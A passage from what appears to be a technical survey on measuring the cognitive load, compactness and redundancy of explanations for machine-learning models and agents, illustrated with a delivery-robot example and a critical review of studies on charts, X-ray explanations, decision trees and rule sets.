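1. For each curve, count the peaks and dips and add one. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three chunks.
2. For each graph with a straight line, add α.
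3. For each bar, add β.

The total is

load = chunks in curves + α × straight-line graphs + β × bars

To find α and β, Abdul and colleagues showed each of 305 people one of 27 charts, with 4, 8 or 12 features and different mixtures of curves, straight lines and bars. People could study the chart for as long as they liked, knowing that they would have to answer questions from memory. The researchers then fitted the logarithm of the reading time to the contents of the chart. If this is the natural logarithm, the coefficients mean the following:

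| Part of the chart | Coefficient | Extra reading time | Weight relative to a chunk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One chunk of a curve | 0.039 | 4% | 1 |
| One straight-line graph | 0.071 | 7% | 1.83 (α) |
| One bar | 0.048 | 5% | 1.23 (β) |

The paper gives the same α but puts β at 0.686, which doesn't follow from its coefficients. That figure is roughly the load of a bar relative to a straight-line graph, but β should be relative to a chunk of a curve. A chart with one three-chunk curve, two straight-line graphs and four bars has a load of 11.6 with a β of 1.23 and 9.4 with 0.686. With either value, a bar takes less effort to read than a straight-line graph. But 0.686 also implies that a bar takes less effort than a chunk of a curve, when the coefficients imply that it takes slightly more.

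The weight for curves is also shaky. In the original fit, each additional curve increased reading time, but each additional chunk within the same number of curves reduced it, which is the opposite of what the count assumes. Nearly all the curves had a similar number of chunks, about 3.4, so the data could hardly separate the effect of a wigglier curve from that of one more curve. The weight of 0.039 combines the two effects. The whole model, which also included people's age and recall, explained 34% of the variation in the logarithm of reading time.

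The main study compared a linear chart, a full additive chart and a COGAM chart for a model of house prices. The researchers picked a COGAM chart that was about as accurate as the additive model and had about as low a load as the linear one, so the test favoured COGAM. Each participant saw one chart. The researchers report 398 participants, but the groups they list add up to 381.

People read the COGAM chart about as fast as the linear one and recalled it about as well. They took longer to read the full additive chart and recalled it less accurately. The chunk count predicted these results. Ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly between the charts and averaged a high 5.77 on a seven-point scale. Since nobody had seen another chart for comparison, these ratings may have the same weakness as those in the typing experiment.

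The order reversed when people, with the chart in front of them again, had to estimate how much the price would change if one feature changed. Their errors were smallest with the full additive chart, larger with COGAM and largest with the linear chart. People can read two values off a curve and compare them, but a bar gives a multiplier and they have to do the arithmetic themselves, which one participant complained about. The linear chart saved people effort while reading, but they needed some of that effort later to answer questions, which measuring only reading time would have missed.

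Of the 1,858 people who attempted the main study, about one in five passed the chart-reading test required to take part. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most ordinary users are not ready for such explanations and may need simpler ones, such as short texts.

### Effort, accuracy and time together

*Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) compared different kinds of explanation rather than versions of one kind. The study recruited 271 medical students and analysed data from 246 of them. Each student judged six chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. One X-ray had no explanation, and the other five each had a different kind of explanation of a neural network's classification. The students rated the mental effort of each judgement from 1 to 7.

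| Explanation | Median effort | Correct | Average time | Mental efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 49% | 72.6 s | −0.34 |
| How the network works in general | 5 | 55% | 51.7 s | −0.15 |
| What change to the image would change the result | 5 | 65% | 49.8 s | −0.11 |
| Similar images with similar results | 4 | 68% | 60.1 s | −0.08 |
| Why the image did not get the other result | 3 | 81% | 38.9 s | 0.23 |
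| Which parts of the image mattered | 2 | 87% | 34.5 s | 0.34 |

Mental efficiency, which Herm adapted from educational research, combines the other three columns. It rises with accuracy and speed and falls with effort. A combined figure is convenient for ranking, but it hides conflicting results in the separate measures. For example, students found the similar images less demanding than the hypothetical changes but took ten seconds longer with them.

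Herm also reports a correlation of −0.86 between effort and accuracy, but it appears to come from only seven points, one for each level of effort. It may therefore be weaker evidence that lighter explanations lead to better decisions than its size suggests. The correlation between effort and time was 0.45.

The results in the table may show that students followed the network with little thought. They had little idea how to judge the images alone, since their score of 49% is what guessing would give. The network was right about 96% of the time in validation, so if an explanation revealed its conclusion, students could do well quickly and easily by following it. The study did not measure such reliance or test whether students could spot the network's mistakes, but Herm sees signs of over-reliance in the results for the simplest explanations. Some of the differences may also be due to the images,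 since each kind of explanation came with only two X-rays, although a physician had checked that the tasks were equally difficult.

Highlighted regions did best here, but they were no help in Towers's Ms. Pac-Man experiment, where people had to infer a goal.

### Using an explanation throughout an episode

None of these experiments involves an agent. The rule sets explained an imaginary recommender system, the charts explained a model that predicts house prices, and the X-ray study used a classifier. Towers's participants did rate how easy explanations of game-playing agents were to use, but such ratings are a crude measure of load. Applying the other results to agents requires some assumptions.

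The biggest is that effort on a single question predicts effort over a whole episode. A classifier gives one answer per case. An agent acts again and again, and someone supervising it may need the explanation at every step. If learning an explanation takes L seconds, and each of T later consultations takes c seconds, then

total time = L + T × c

Suppose one version of the robot's rules uses named concepts and takes 60 seconds to learn, then 4 seconds per step. Another version has everything written out and takes 20 seconds to learn, then 6 seconds per step. For a single question, the second version is faster, at 26 seconds compared with 64. The two are level after 20 steps, and over 100 steps the version with names saves 160 seconds. Lage and colleagues measured something close to the single question, because the alien and the rules changed each time, so their finding that names slow people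 down might not hold for an agent whose rules stay the same. This fits the point by Milani and colleagues that some formats are hard at first but worthwhile for long-term users.

If readers do not get faster with practice, six extra seconds for one new concept at each step would add ten minutes to an episode of 100 steps. The agent may also not wait for the reader. If the robot acts once a second, a supervisor can't spend six seconds on one concept, and must either check only some of the steps or answer in a hurry. Accuracy was lower in the pilot studies with time limits, which suggests that hurried supervisors would make more mistakes. Accuracy did not fall in the main experiments, but those let people take their time.

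Another assumption is that the input is small and fixed. Participants in the rule experiment were given three facts that did not change. To apply a rule to an agent, the reader first has to work out the agent's state, which changes at every step. This is easy for the delivery robot, whose state has three features, but hardly possible for the basketball game in XRL-Bench, which has 520.

People also have expectations about agents, which the aliens were invented to avoid. Someone who expects a robot to recharge when its battery is low has less to learn from most of the rules, but may have to think harder about state 7, where the robot moves instead.

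A single rating at the end of an episode would not show this difference between states. Xie and Salvendy, whose framework Babaei and colleagues describe, distinguish the peak load during a task, the average load and the accumulated load, which is the total over time. It is unclear how much each affects the rating people give afterwards. An explanation that is easy in seven states but confusing in state 7 has a low average load and a high peak. If a supervisor has to decide in state 7 whether to step in, the peak matters more. Asking for a quick rating several times during the episode would show where the load is highest, but it would also interrupt the reader.

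## Compactness: how the size of an explanation is counted

Measuring cognitive load requires readers, who are slow and expensive to recruit, so researchers often measure compactness instead, which a computer can do instantly. They hope that a smaller explanation takes less effort to read. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019), which presents a way to learn policies as decision trees, explicitly assumes this. In support, it cites a decision tree that fully explained an early chess program but was so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding it.

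A huge tree is hard to read, but it is less obvious what to count when measuring its size, or whether a modest difference in the count matters to a reader.

### What researchers count

| Form of explanation | Usual counts |
| --- | --- |
| Rules | Rules, conditions, and conditions in the longest rule |
| Decision tree | Leaves (the ends of branches, which give the actions), depth (tests on the longest path) and average path length |
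| Highlighted inputs | Features highlighted |
| Policy summary | Scenes |
| Counterfactual | Features that have to change |

Some of these counts need a further decision. A saliency map gives every pixel a value, so the number of highlighted pixels depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off. Five still images and five ten-second videos both count as five scenes. Counting the features changed in a counterfactual does not measure how much each feature, such as speed, changes.

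For the delivery robot in state 7, a map that marks the load and the obstacle has a size of two. The counterfactual "without the load, it would have recharged" has a size of one. In state 6, where the robot recharges, no single change would make it move, so a counterfactual about moving needs at least two changes.

An explanation of a whole policy also has two sizes, its total size and the size of the part someone reads to find one action. VIPER's tree for Pong, from the section on comparing actions, had 769 nodes, of which 384 were tests and 385 were leaves. If the tree is well balanced, a single decision takes only about nine tests. An operator who wants the next action needs only those tests, while an engineer who wants to know whether the paddle can ever get stuck may need all 384.

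Kohler and colleagues take this distinction from Lipton's discussion of simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out a policy's action by hand. In one sense, it depends on the effort of computing a single action, and in another, on the effort of reading the entire policy. Kohler and colleagues therefore object to measuring a tree only by its number of nodes, because nobody visits every node to make one decision.

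### Counting the robot's explanations

These are the counts for the four explanations of the robot:

| Explanation | Rules, lines or leaves | Conditions | Longest rule or path | States it gets right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short rules | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 of 8 |
| Exact rules | 5 | 10 | 2 | 8 of 8 |
| Ordered list | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 of 8 |
| Tree | 5 | 12 | 3 | 8 of 8 |

The figure of 12 for the tree is the total number of questions along its five paths. Because the paths share questions, the diagram contains only four, so a researcher could report either 4 or 12 for the same tree.

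If all states are equally common, the tree takes an average of 2.25 tests per decision, with three in states 7 and 8 and two in the other six. The ordered list takes 2.6 checks on average if the reader stops at the first condition that fails in each line. That includes checking for an obstacle a second time in line 3. A reader who remembers the answer from line 1 needs 2.25 checks, the same as with the tree.

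The ordered list looks like the simplest explanation when measured by number of conditions. It has fewer conditions than the short rules, even though it also covers the exception in state 7. The count is low because it leaves out each later line's unstated condition that no earlier line applies. If each line had to stand alone, the second would become two rules, "low battery and obstacle" and "low battery and no load", and the last would need three conditions. The list would then have five rules and 11 conditions, about the same as the exact rules.

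The short rules shrink in the same way when they become an ordered list:

1. If the battery is low, recharge.
2. Otherwise, if there is an obstacle, wait.
3. Otherwise, move.

This version has two conditions instead of five and gives the same action in every state. The fair comparison is therefore between explanations in the same format:

| Format | Conditions without the exception for state 7 | Conditions with it |
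| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules in any order | 5 | 10 |
| Ordered list | 2 | 4 |
| Tree, counting questions in the diagram | 2 | 4 |
| Tree, summed over paths | 5 | 12 |

Within every row, the exact version is at least twice as large. Comparisons across rows can support almost any conclusion, so counts of conditions are comparable only within one format. The number of distinct features depends less on format. The short rules use two features, and the other three explanations use three. But this measure is very coarse, since a tree with hundreds of tests could also use only three features.

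### Inference time and bytes

Researchers who want to compare a tree with an equation or a small neural network need a measure that applies to all of them. Kohler and colleagues propose using the time a computer takes to work out one action as a proxy for the effort of computing it, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

They started with trained neural networks for 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. The Atari policies received the positions of objects instead of pixels. The 40,000 or so small policies that they distilled from these networks were of four types:

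- Linear policies compute a weighted sum of the features for each action.
- Decision trees test one feature at a time, and came in five sizes.
- Oblique trees can combine several features in one test, and also came in five sizes.
- Small neural networks came in four sizes.

About 35,000 of the policies were for the classic control problems and only about 400 for the Atari games.

Before measuring, the researchers "unfolded" each policy by rewriting it as a plain Python program that spells out every operation in sequence. Without this step, the program would contain a single command to predict the action, which looks the same for a tiny tree and a large network. The unfolded linear policy for Mountain Car, where a car has to climb a hill, computes one sum for each of three actions, using six multiplications in all, and picks the action with the largest sum.

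Unfolding also removes differences that don't affect a reader. Software libraries may process the numbers in a network all at once, or on special hardware, while a set of rules runs step by step. Starting up a library can also take much longer than the calculation itself. When Kohler and colleagues measured policies without unfolding them, policies of the same type got almost the same score whatever their size. This contradicts earlier studies, in which a model's size affected how easy people found it to understand.

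In an earlier paper from the same group, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) timed oblique trees with 64 tests as library objects and as plain Python code. The library version took 236 microseconds per action on average. The paper's text gives 79 microseconds for plain code, but the results in its table average 7.9, so the library version took about 30 times as long. Both versions run the same tree, so run time can differ 30-fold without a matching difference in how hard the tree is to read.

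### Why the two proxies disagree

After unfolding, trees had shorter inference times than networks, but a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

A decision tree uses only one of its paths for each decision, while a network uses all its weights. A balanced tree with 128 leaves has 127 tests, and each decision uses seven of them. Doubling the number of leaves roughly doubles the size of the program but adds only one test to each decision. Doubling the number of weights in a network roughly doubles both its size and the calculation needed for each decision.

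This matches the two kinds of simulatability. A large tree can be manageable for someone who only needs the next action, but Lipton argues that a compact network may be easier than a very deep tree for someone who wants to understand the whole policy. Kohler and colleagues therefore keep both measures.

The byte count may also penalise trees for their indentation. The researchers used Python's standard layout, which indents each nested test by four more spaces. If those spaces count as bytes, a deep tree gets a worse score because of formatting that probably makes it easier to read.

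### Size and return

Kohler and colleagues then ran the best policy of each type for each task for another 100 episodes. Simplifying a policy did not always lower its return. In Lunar Lander, policies could become simpler up to a point without any loss, and only policies that were simple enough solved Pong. The researchers suggest that limiting complexity can help a policy generalise, as it does in other kinds of machine learning.

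No type of policy was best in every environment. Under every proxy used, a small network offered the best balance of simplicity and return in Lunar Lander, and a tree did in Pong. None of the small policies solved Seaquest, a game with 180 features, but fairly simple ones solved Pong, which has 20, and a running-robot task, which has 17.

The number of features was also the best predictor of how complex a good policy would be. In a statistical model that predicted the proxies from each task's properties, the number of features accounted for 81% of the total importance for inference time and 36% for size. These percentages are rough because there were only 16 tasks, but they suggest that compact explanations will be hardest to find for agents with the most complicated inputs.

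The effort of using an explanation can add up over an episode. Kohler and colleagues added up inference time over whole episodes, and the trade-offs between simplicity and return stayed the same. They note that such totals are hard to interpret when the policy affects how long an episode lasts. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm upward, a better policy finishes sooner and so gets a lower total even if each step is just as hard to follow.

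The study had no human readers. Its main evidence for the proxies is that they lead to similar conclusions to earlier user studies, most of which found trees easier to understand than equations. That evidence is somewhat circular, because agreement with user studies was also a reason for unfolding the policies. Networks with worse scores also took much longer to verify, meaning that a program needed more time to prove that they would never take a given action in a given range of states. This connects the proxies to another kind of work done by a computer, but doesn't show how hard the policies are for a person to understand.

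### Penalties for size

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues for counting on different grounds. User studies can suffer from confirmation bias, especially if the explanation they test doesn't reflect how the agent works. Rosenfeld therefore proposes four measures that don't depend on users' reactions:

- D is the difference in performance between the agent's model and a transparent one.
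- R is the number of rules.
- F is the number of features.
- S is the stability of the explanation when the data change slightly.

R and F turn size into a penalty on performance:

penalty = λ × max(size − c, 0)

Here c is the number of rules or features an explanation can have without penalty, and λ is the penalty for each additional one. In Rosenfeld's example, λ is 0.005 and c is 1, so an explanation with five rules has a penalty of 0.02, or two percentage points of accuracy. If c were 5, the same explanation would have no penalty.

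The free allowance is sensible, since going from two rules to three probably matters less than going from 20 to 30. But with Rosenfeld's example values, the robot's exact rules would lose 0.02 and the ordered list 0.015, although both describe the same policy. The penalty therefore depends on the explanation's format, as do the counts it is based on.

The measure also depends on people more than it seems to. Rosenfeld suggests that c might be around seven for features, based on Miller's estimate of working memory, but leaves the value for each purpose to further studies. User studies could also help to set λ. Rosenfeld didn't test the proposal experimentally, so the right penalty for each additional rule is still unknown.

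### Formulas fitted to people's answers

Another approach is to weight the parts of an explanation differently. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) does this for policies in the form of equations, using a weighted count of the variables, constants and functions. The weights come from a commercial program for finding equations, and domain experts can change them in advance to suit what they find readable.

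Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, estimated the weights from data instead. They asked 334 people eight multiple-choice questions each about randomly generated formulas. Four were about a formula's output, such as its value for given inputs, and four were about its behaviour, such as whether it stays within bounds when one variable changes. People also stated how confident they were in each answer.

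The researchers grouped formulas with the same structure and multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence. They then fitted this equation, which gives a score in percent:

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n₁ − 3.4n₂ − 4.5n₃

ℓ is the length of the formula, counting every variable, constant and operation. n₁ is the number of operations, and n₂ is the number that are not basic arithmetic, such as powers, roots, sines and cosines. n₃ counts how often such operations follow one another directly, as in the sine of a square root.

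Length affects a formula's readability score least. Adding another number lowers the score by 0.9 points, but applying a cosine lowers it by at least 4.1, so counting only symbols misses most of the difference. When Virgolin and colleagues used the equation to search for readable formulas, they often got slightly longer formulas than a search for short ones produced, but with fewer of the difficult operations.

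The equation, fitted to only 73 groups of formulas, explains about half of the variation between them. The respondents came from university departments, a mathematics forum and Twitter, so they may have been better at mathematics than most people who would supervise an agent.

*Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data for classification* (2012) reports a much closer fit, with a correlation of 0.96 between people's ratings of 25 expressions and a linear model of the expressions' structure. Longer and more deeply nested expressions seemed harder, while those made of a few compact blocks seemed easier. However, the model used several properties to fit only 25 expressions. Ratings may also follow visible length more closely than success does, because a long expression looks difficult even to someone who could solve it.

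### Applying the formula to policies

Custode and Iacca (2020), in *Evolutionary learning of interpretable decision trees*, turned the equation of Virgolin and colleagues into a complexity score for learned policies. They reversed the signs, so that a lower score is better, and changed the constant so that a policy that always takes the same action scores 0:

M = −0.2 + 0.2ℓ + 0.5n₁ + 3.4n₂ + 4.5n₃

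These are their scores for policies that balance a pole on a cart:

| Policy | Average return (maximum 500) | M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree with one test on a weighted sum of four features | 500 | 24.1 |
| Tree with two tests on one feature each | 500 | 35.6 |
| Neural networks from other papers | 98 to 500 | 1,157 to 5,170,175 |

The gap between the trees and the networks is plausible, but the size of the larger numbers means little because the survey used small formulas. Custode acknowledges in a later thesis that the original equation was meant for such formulas, not for large models.

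The order of the two trees is harder to believe. To use the second tree, a reader checks whether the pole's angular velocity is below 0.074 and, if so, whether its angle is below 0.022. To use the first, the reader must multiply four measurements by numbers such as −0.543 and −0.904, add the results and compare the total with −0.169. Most people would surely need longer for the first tree, and the user studies that Kohler and colleagues cite found ordinary trees easier than oblique ones.

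The formula gives the opposite answer because it groups "if" and "less than", which are not arithmetic, with functions such as powers and cosines. The survey produced high weights for those functions but had no questions about "if" or "less than". A comparison adds 8.6 to the score and a multiplication only 0.7, so the formula counts one comparison as about as hard as twelve multiplications.

For trees that test one feature at a time, each test adds 17.8 to M. The tree with two tests scores 35.6, and one with six tests for Mountain Car scores 106.8. Within this format, the fitted formula therefore ranks trees as a plain count of tests would. The weights affect the ranking only when explanations in different formats are compared, and they are least reliable for those comparisons.

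Another result for Mountain Car shows why a size score should be paired with a measure of fidelity or performance. The tree with the best possible complexity score, 0, had shrunk to a single action and had the worst possible return, −200.

### What people say about the policies

The main evidence from human participants about whole policies comes from a 2024 paper by Kohler and colleagues. They showed 19 machine learning practitioners four policies for Pong: a set of polynomial equations with dozens of coefficients, a long list of rules, a policy that used logic, and a short Python program from their own method. Participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on how well they could see which features mattered, how well they could follow the choice of action, how much they trusted the policy, and how easily they could correct it. The Python program got the highest ratings.

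This fits the idea that compact explanations are easier to understand, but it is weak evidence for any particular count. The policies differed in format as well as size, so we can't tell from the ratings which of the two mattered. Participants were also told that they did not have to read the policies carefully, only to understand the principle of each, so their answers are closer to first impressions than to a test of whether they could predict an action. The researchers call the study limited and recommend a more varied group of participants.

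Studies of human performance only partly support the use of counts. In the experiments from the previous section, each new concept slowed readers of rule sets far more than each extra line did, and the number of chunks in a chart left most of the variation in reading time unexplained. Neither those experiments nor the survey by Virgolin and colleagues used an agent's policy.

### Features that mean nothing to the reader

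Counts also don't reflect how familiar the features are. The method in the 2024 paper by Kohler and colleagues builds tests from the difference between two features, which they say is easy to understand, for example as a distance. That is true of a test in their Pong program that subtracts the height of the ball from the height of the player's paddle. It is less true of a test in their Seaquest program that subtracts the previous horizontal position of a submarine from the vertical position of a shark. Both tests have two features, one subtraction and one threshold, so every count in this section gives them the same size.

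Their program for fertilising maize is an even clearer case. It explains a rule written by a human expert, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program has only five tests and reproduces the expert's actions with 100% accuracy, but one test checks whether the nitrogen applied minus the plant's biomass is below −930.64. An agronomist confirmed that the program's features make sense for the crop, but a farmer would learn the schedule much faster from the expert's three dates.

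Rosenfeld's partial solution is to count a combined feature as one unit only if the intended users understand it as well as an ordinary feature. The height difference in Pong would then count as one unit, and the combination of shark and submarine would not. But someone would have to find out what the users understand, so the count would no longer be independent of people.

Byte counts can favour less familiar wording. In the unfolded programs of the 2025 study, features have names such as "s[0]", which takes four bytes, while "pole angle" takes ten but is far more informative. Inference time does not depend on names. It also barely reflects how much harder it is for a person to multiply two numbers than to compare them, because a computer does both almost equally fast.

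The short Pong program from 2024 tested the height of the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball so closely in training that the two heights have a correlation of 99.9%. Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's. The edited program played as well as before and, unlike the original, kept its performance when the opponent stopped moving after each shot. The program was short enough to search by eye, but a reader could see the fault only because the test named the opponent.

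## Redundancy: how repetition and surplus content are counted

A size count weights every condition equally, including those that could be removed without losing anything. Redundancy measures are meant to identify this surplus. Researchers use "redundancy" for four different things, and an explanation can have a lot of one kind without having the others.

| Kind of redundancy | Test | In the robot example |
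| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlapping rules | Do two rules apply to the same state? | Exact rules: states 3 and 6 |
| Droppable conditions | Without this condition, do the others still guarantee the same action? | Tree: two conditions |
| Repeated features | Does a feature appear more than once? | Tree: two questions about the obstacle |
| Near-identical scenes | Is a scene very similar to another one in the summary? | A summary that shows both state 5 and state 6 |

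Nauta and colleagues list two measures of redundancy (overlap ratio and information gain) but give no formula for either. The overlap ratio suits whole rules, and information gain suits single conditions or features.

### Overlapping rules

Let cover(r) be the set of recorded states to which rule r applies. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, define the overlap rate of rule r with rule q as

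overlap rate(r, q) = |cover(r) ∩ cover(q)| / |cover(r)|

This is the share of r's states to which q also applies. Zhang and Gionis (2020), in *Diverse Rule Sets*, divide by the number of states to which at least one of the two rules applies, which gives the Jaccard index:

Jaccard(r, q) = |cover(r) ∩ cover(q)| / |cover(r) ∪ cover(q)|

Two of the robot's exact rules are for recharging, one under "low battery and obstacle" and the other under "low battery and no load". Each applies to two states, and they share state 6. If each state counts once, the overlap rate is 50% and the Jaccard index is one third. The two rules for moving share state 3 and have the same scores. The tree's paths never overlap, because each state follows only one path.

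The formulas give different results when one rule applies only where another already does. Suppose somebody adds "if the battery is low and there is an obstacle and a load, recharge" to the short rules, which already say to recharge whenever the battery is low. The new rule applies only to state 5 and is superfluous. Its overlap rate with the old rule is 100%, but the Jaccard index is only 25%, because the old rule applies to four states. Zhang and Gionis reward rule sets with low Jaccard indices and acknowledge that small redundant rules can score well this way. They rely on other parts of their method to keep such rules out.

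Both formulas use recorded states, so the scores depend on which states were recorded, just as agreement rates do. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) instead uses a logical test, in which two rules overlap if any possible state meets the conditions of both. A user can exclude impossible cases by adding facts, for example that nobody without a job earns a salary above 50,000.

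### When overlapping rules conflict

Overlapping rules are redundant only if they give the same action. If they give different actions in any state they both cover, as when they list the same conditions under different actions, they conflict, which Siala and colleagues call negative overlap.

One way to try to repair the short rules would be to add the exception "if the path is clear and there is a load, move". In state 7, the rule to recharge and the rule to move would then both apply. Deleting either would lose information, so neither is surplus, but the reader would have no way to choose between them. The ordered list provides one by putting the exception first.

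The same condition can appear in rules for different actions without causing a conflict. For example, "battery is high" appears in both a rule for waiting and a rule for moving, but the rules differ in their condition about the obstacle.

Conflicts are common in learned rule sets. Siala and colleagues examined all pairs of rules that predict different outcomes. About half of these pairs overlapped with Orange, a widely used data-mining tool, and 99% did with Boomer, which deliberately combines many overlapping rules to improve accuracy. Local explanations can conflict too. The Anchors method explains one decision at a time by giving conditions that should be sufficient for it. Siala and colleagues found conflicting anchors in all twelve combinations of three datasets and four kinds of model, in 0.25% to 9.4% of the pairs. Someone who collected such explanations of an agent's separate actions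 might therefore end up with contradictory rules, which the activation rate described earlier would not reveal.

A low overlap score can also be misleading, because the easiest way for a rule set to avoid overlap is to apply to few states or none. Zhang and Gionis describe small overlap as the key property of an earlier method, Interpretable Decision Sets. When Antony and colleagues tested that method on twelve datasets, its rules applied to only 35% of new cases on average. The rest got a default answer with no explanation.

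Antony and colleagues therefore maximise coverage while limiting overlap. Their main algorithm picks the rule that covers the most cases, discards every other rule if the chosen rule covers too many of the same cases, and repeats. The resulting rules covered 97% of new cases on average. The limit on overlap was loose, set between 40% and 80% of a discarded rule's cases, and the paper doesn't report how much overlap remained.

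### Conditions that can be dropped

Decision trees have no overlap, but their paths often contain conditions that the outcome doesn't depend on. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, give a test for finding them. For a tree that represents a policy, it works like this:

1. Choose a path and list all the paths that end in a different action.
2. Remove one condition from the chosen path.
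3. Check that each listed path still contradicts at least one of the remaining conditions.
4. If so, leave the condition out. If not, put it back.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other conditions.

The check works because a state can reach a different action only along one of the listed paths. If the remaining conditions rule out all of those paths, they guarantee the action by themselves.

The robot's path for state 7 is "low battery, clear path, load: move". Three paths in the tree end in another action:

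| Path to another action | Conditions that exclude it |
| --- | --- |
| High battery, obstacle: wait | Low battery, clear path |
| Low battery, obstacle: recharge | Clear path |
| Low battery, clear path, no load: recharge | Load |

"Clear path" and "load" exclude all three, so "low battery" is droppable. By the same test, "clear path" is droppable on the path for state 8, "low battery, clear path, no load: recharge". The tree's other three paths have no droppable conditions.

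The test must remove conditions one at a time and keep track of those already removed. For example, the rule "low battery, obstacle, no load: recharge" describes state 6 in full. Either "obstacle" or "no load" can be removed, but not both, because the robot moves in state 7 despite its low battery. A researcher who tested each condition separately would count two removable conditions, although only one can be removed. The order of the test determines which one remains.

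Removing the surplus conditions from one path takes time at most proportional to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of features. Checking whether a path has any droppable condition takes time proportional to the size of the tree. Finding the shortest explanation of a decision is much harder (NP-hard), so the method instead produces one from which no more conditions can be removed. In the 2020 experiments, removing the surplus took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for trees that had taken 70 seconds to train.

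### How common droppable conditions are

Izza and colleagues ran the test on trees that two programs had learned from public datasets. Interpretable AI, a commercial program, searches for an optimal tree, limited here to six conditions per path. ITI, an older program, usually produced deeper trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in Interpretable AI's trees had droppable conditions, compared with 46.9% in ITI's. A higher limit would mostly have increased Interpretable AI's share.

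Individual tasks can differ widely from these averages. In Interpretable AI's trees, 80% of the paths had droppable conditions when the task was to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, but only 1% did when it was to recognise the 26 letters of the alphabet. The number of possible outcomes probably explains much of this gap. A condition is droppable only if the states that fail it but meet the path's other conditions lead to the same outcome, which happens less often with 26 outcomes than with two. Siala and colleagues also found fewer droppable conditions in trees with more outcomes. An agent with three actions may therefore have a more redundant tree than an agent with eighteen.

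A longer paper, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022), also examined published trees. Most of the example trees from textbooks and surveys had conditions that could be dropped. So did trees from papers on optimal sparse trees, which are meant to be small and readable. Between 55% and 75% of the paths in those trees had such conditions, and one path with five conditions needed only two.

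Better training can't always prevent redundancy in a decision tree. Suppose an alarm should sound if any of ten sensors detects smoke. A tree has to test the sensors one by one, so one of its paths includes nine sensors that detect nothing and a tenth that detects smoke. The tenth sensor alone would be enough to explain the alarm. Izza and colleagues prove that every exact tree for such a rule has a path like this, whatever order the sensors are tested in. With m sensors, the path is m times as long as it needs to be.

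### Removing one kind of redundancy can create another

Removing the tree's two droppable conditions and writing each path as a rule produces the exact rules:

| | Tree | Exact rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions, summed over paths or rules | 12 | 10 |
| Droppable conditions | 2 | 0 |
| States covered twice | 0 | 2 |
| States with the right action | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The rule for state 7 no longer has a battery condition, so it also applies to state 3, which already had a rule. The rule for state 8 no longer has an obstacle condition, so it also applies to state 6. The overlapping rules agree on the action, so fidelity stays at 100%, but the overlap is a new kind of redundancy that replaces the one removed.

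For this policy, every exact set of rules that a reader can check in any order has at least one of the two kinds of redundancy. The only rule without droppable conditions that fits state 5 is "low battery and obstacle", and the only one that fits state 8 is "low battery and no load". An exact set without droppable conditions must contain both, and they overlap in state 6. For the same reason, it must contain the rules for states 4 and 7, which overlap in state 3.

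Izza and colleagues prove more generally that a tree has no droppable conditions only if its paths form a set of non-overlapping rules that are already as short as possible. They consider such trees very unlikely in practice. A single redundancy score that added up overlaps and droppable conditions would therefore depend on how the researcher weighted the two, and nobody has established how much either one hinders a reader.

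### Features that appear more than once

Counting repeated features is simpler:

repeats = 1 − (number of different features / number of times a feature appears)

| Explanation | Appearances | Different features | Repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short rules | 5 | 2 | 60% |
| Exact rules | 10 | 3 | 70% |
| Ordered list | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| Tree, counting questions in the diagram | 4 | 3 | 25% |

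The exact rules contain the most repetition, although none of their conditions can be removed. Rules that a reader can check in any order must each state all their conditions. This formula therefore mostly measures the format of the rules, as counts of conditions do.

Repetition along a single path is more likely to be surplus. Suppose the robot measured its battery as a percentage, and a path tested whether the charge was below 50% and later whether it was below 20%. If both answers are yes, the second makes the first unnecessary. *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022) counts only the tests still needed after this kind of simplification and calls this number the explanation size. The paper's algorithm keeps both the explanation size and the depth of the tree low during training. On 20 datasets, its trees were about as accurate as those of CART,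 a standard method, and allowed much simpler explanations.

In the robot's original tree, no path tests the same feature twice, so each path's explanation size equals its length and would not reveal either droppable condition. Siala and colleagues test separately for two kinds of redundancy. A condition is locally redundant if the rest of its own rule implies it, as with the 50% threshold. It is globally redundant if it can be dropped only because other rules already give the same outcome in the states that dropping it would add, as with the tree's two droppable conditions.

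These are their results for trees that predict a category (classification) or a number (regression):

| Trees | Number tested | With local redundancy | With global redundancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| scikit-learn, classification | 175 | 123 | 175 |
| Interpretable AI, classification | 177 | 82 | 135 |
| scikit-learn, regression | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Interpretable AI, regression | 28 | 25 | 2 |

The scikit-learn library builds a tree one test at a time, without searching for the best overall tree. On average, a third of the conditions in its classification trees were globally redundant. The figure was 10% in the affected trees from Interpretable AI, so a more thorough search seems to reduce the surplus. Regression trees had almost no global redundancy, since two paths rarely predict exactly the same number. Trees that imitate a policy with numerical actions would probably be similar. Their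 surplus would be mainly repeated thresholds, which Souza and colleagues' measure does detect.

None of these trees came from a policy. The tests would work on one, but the rates might differ.

### Information gain

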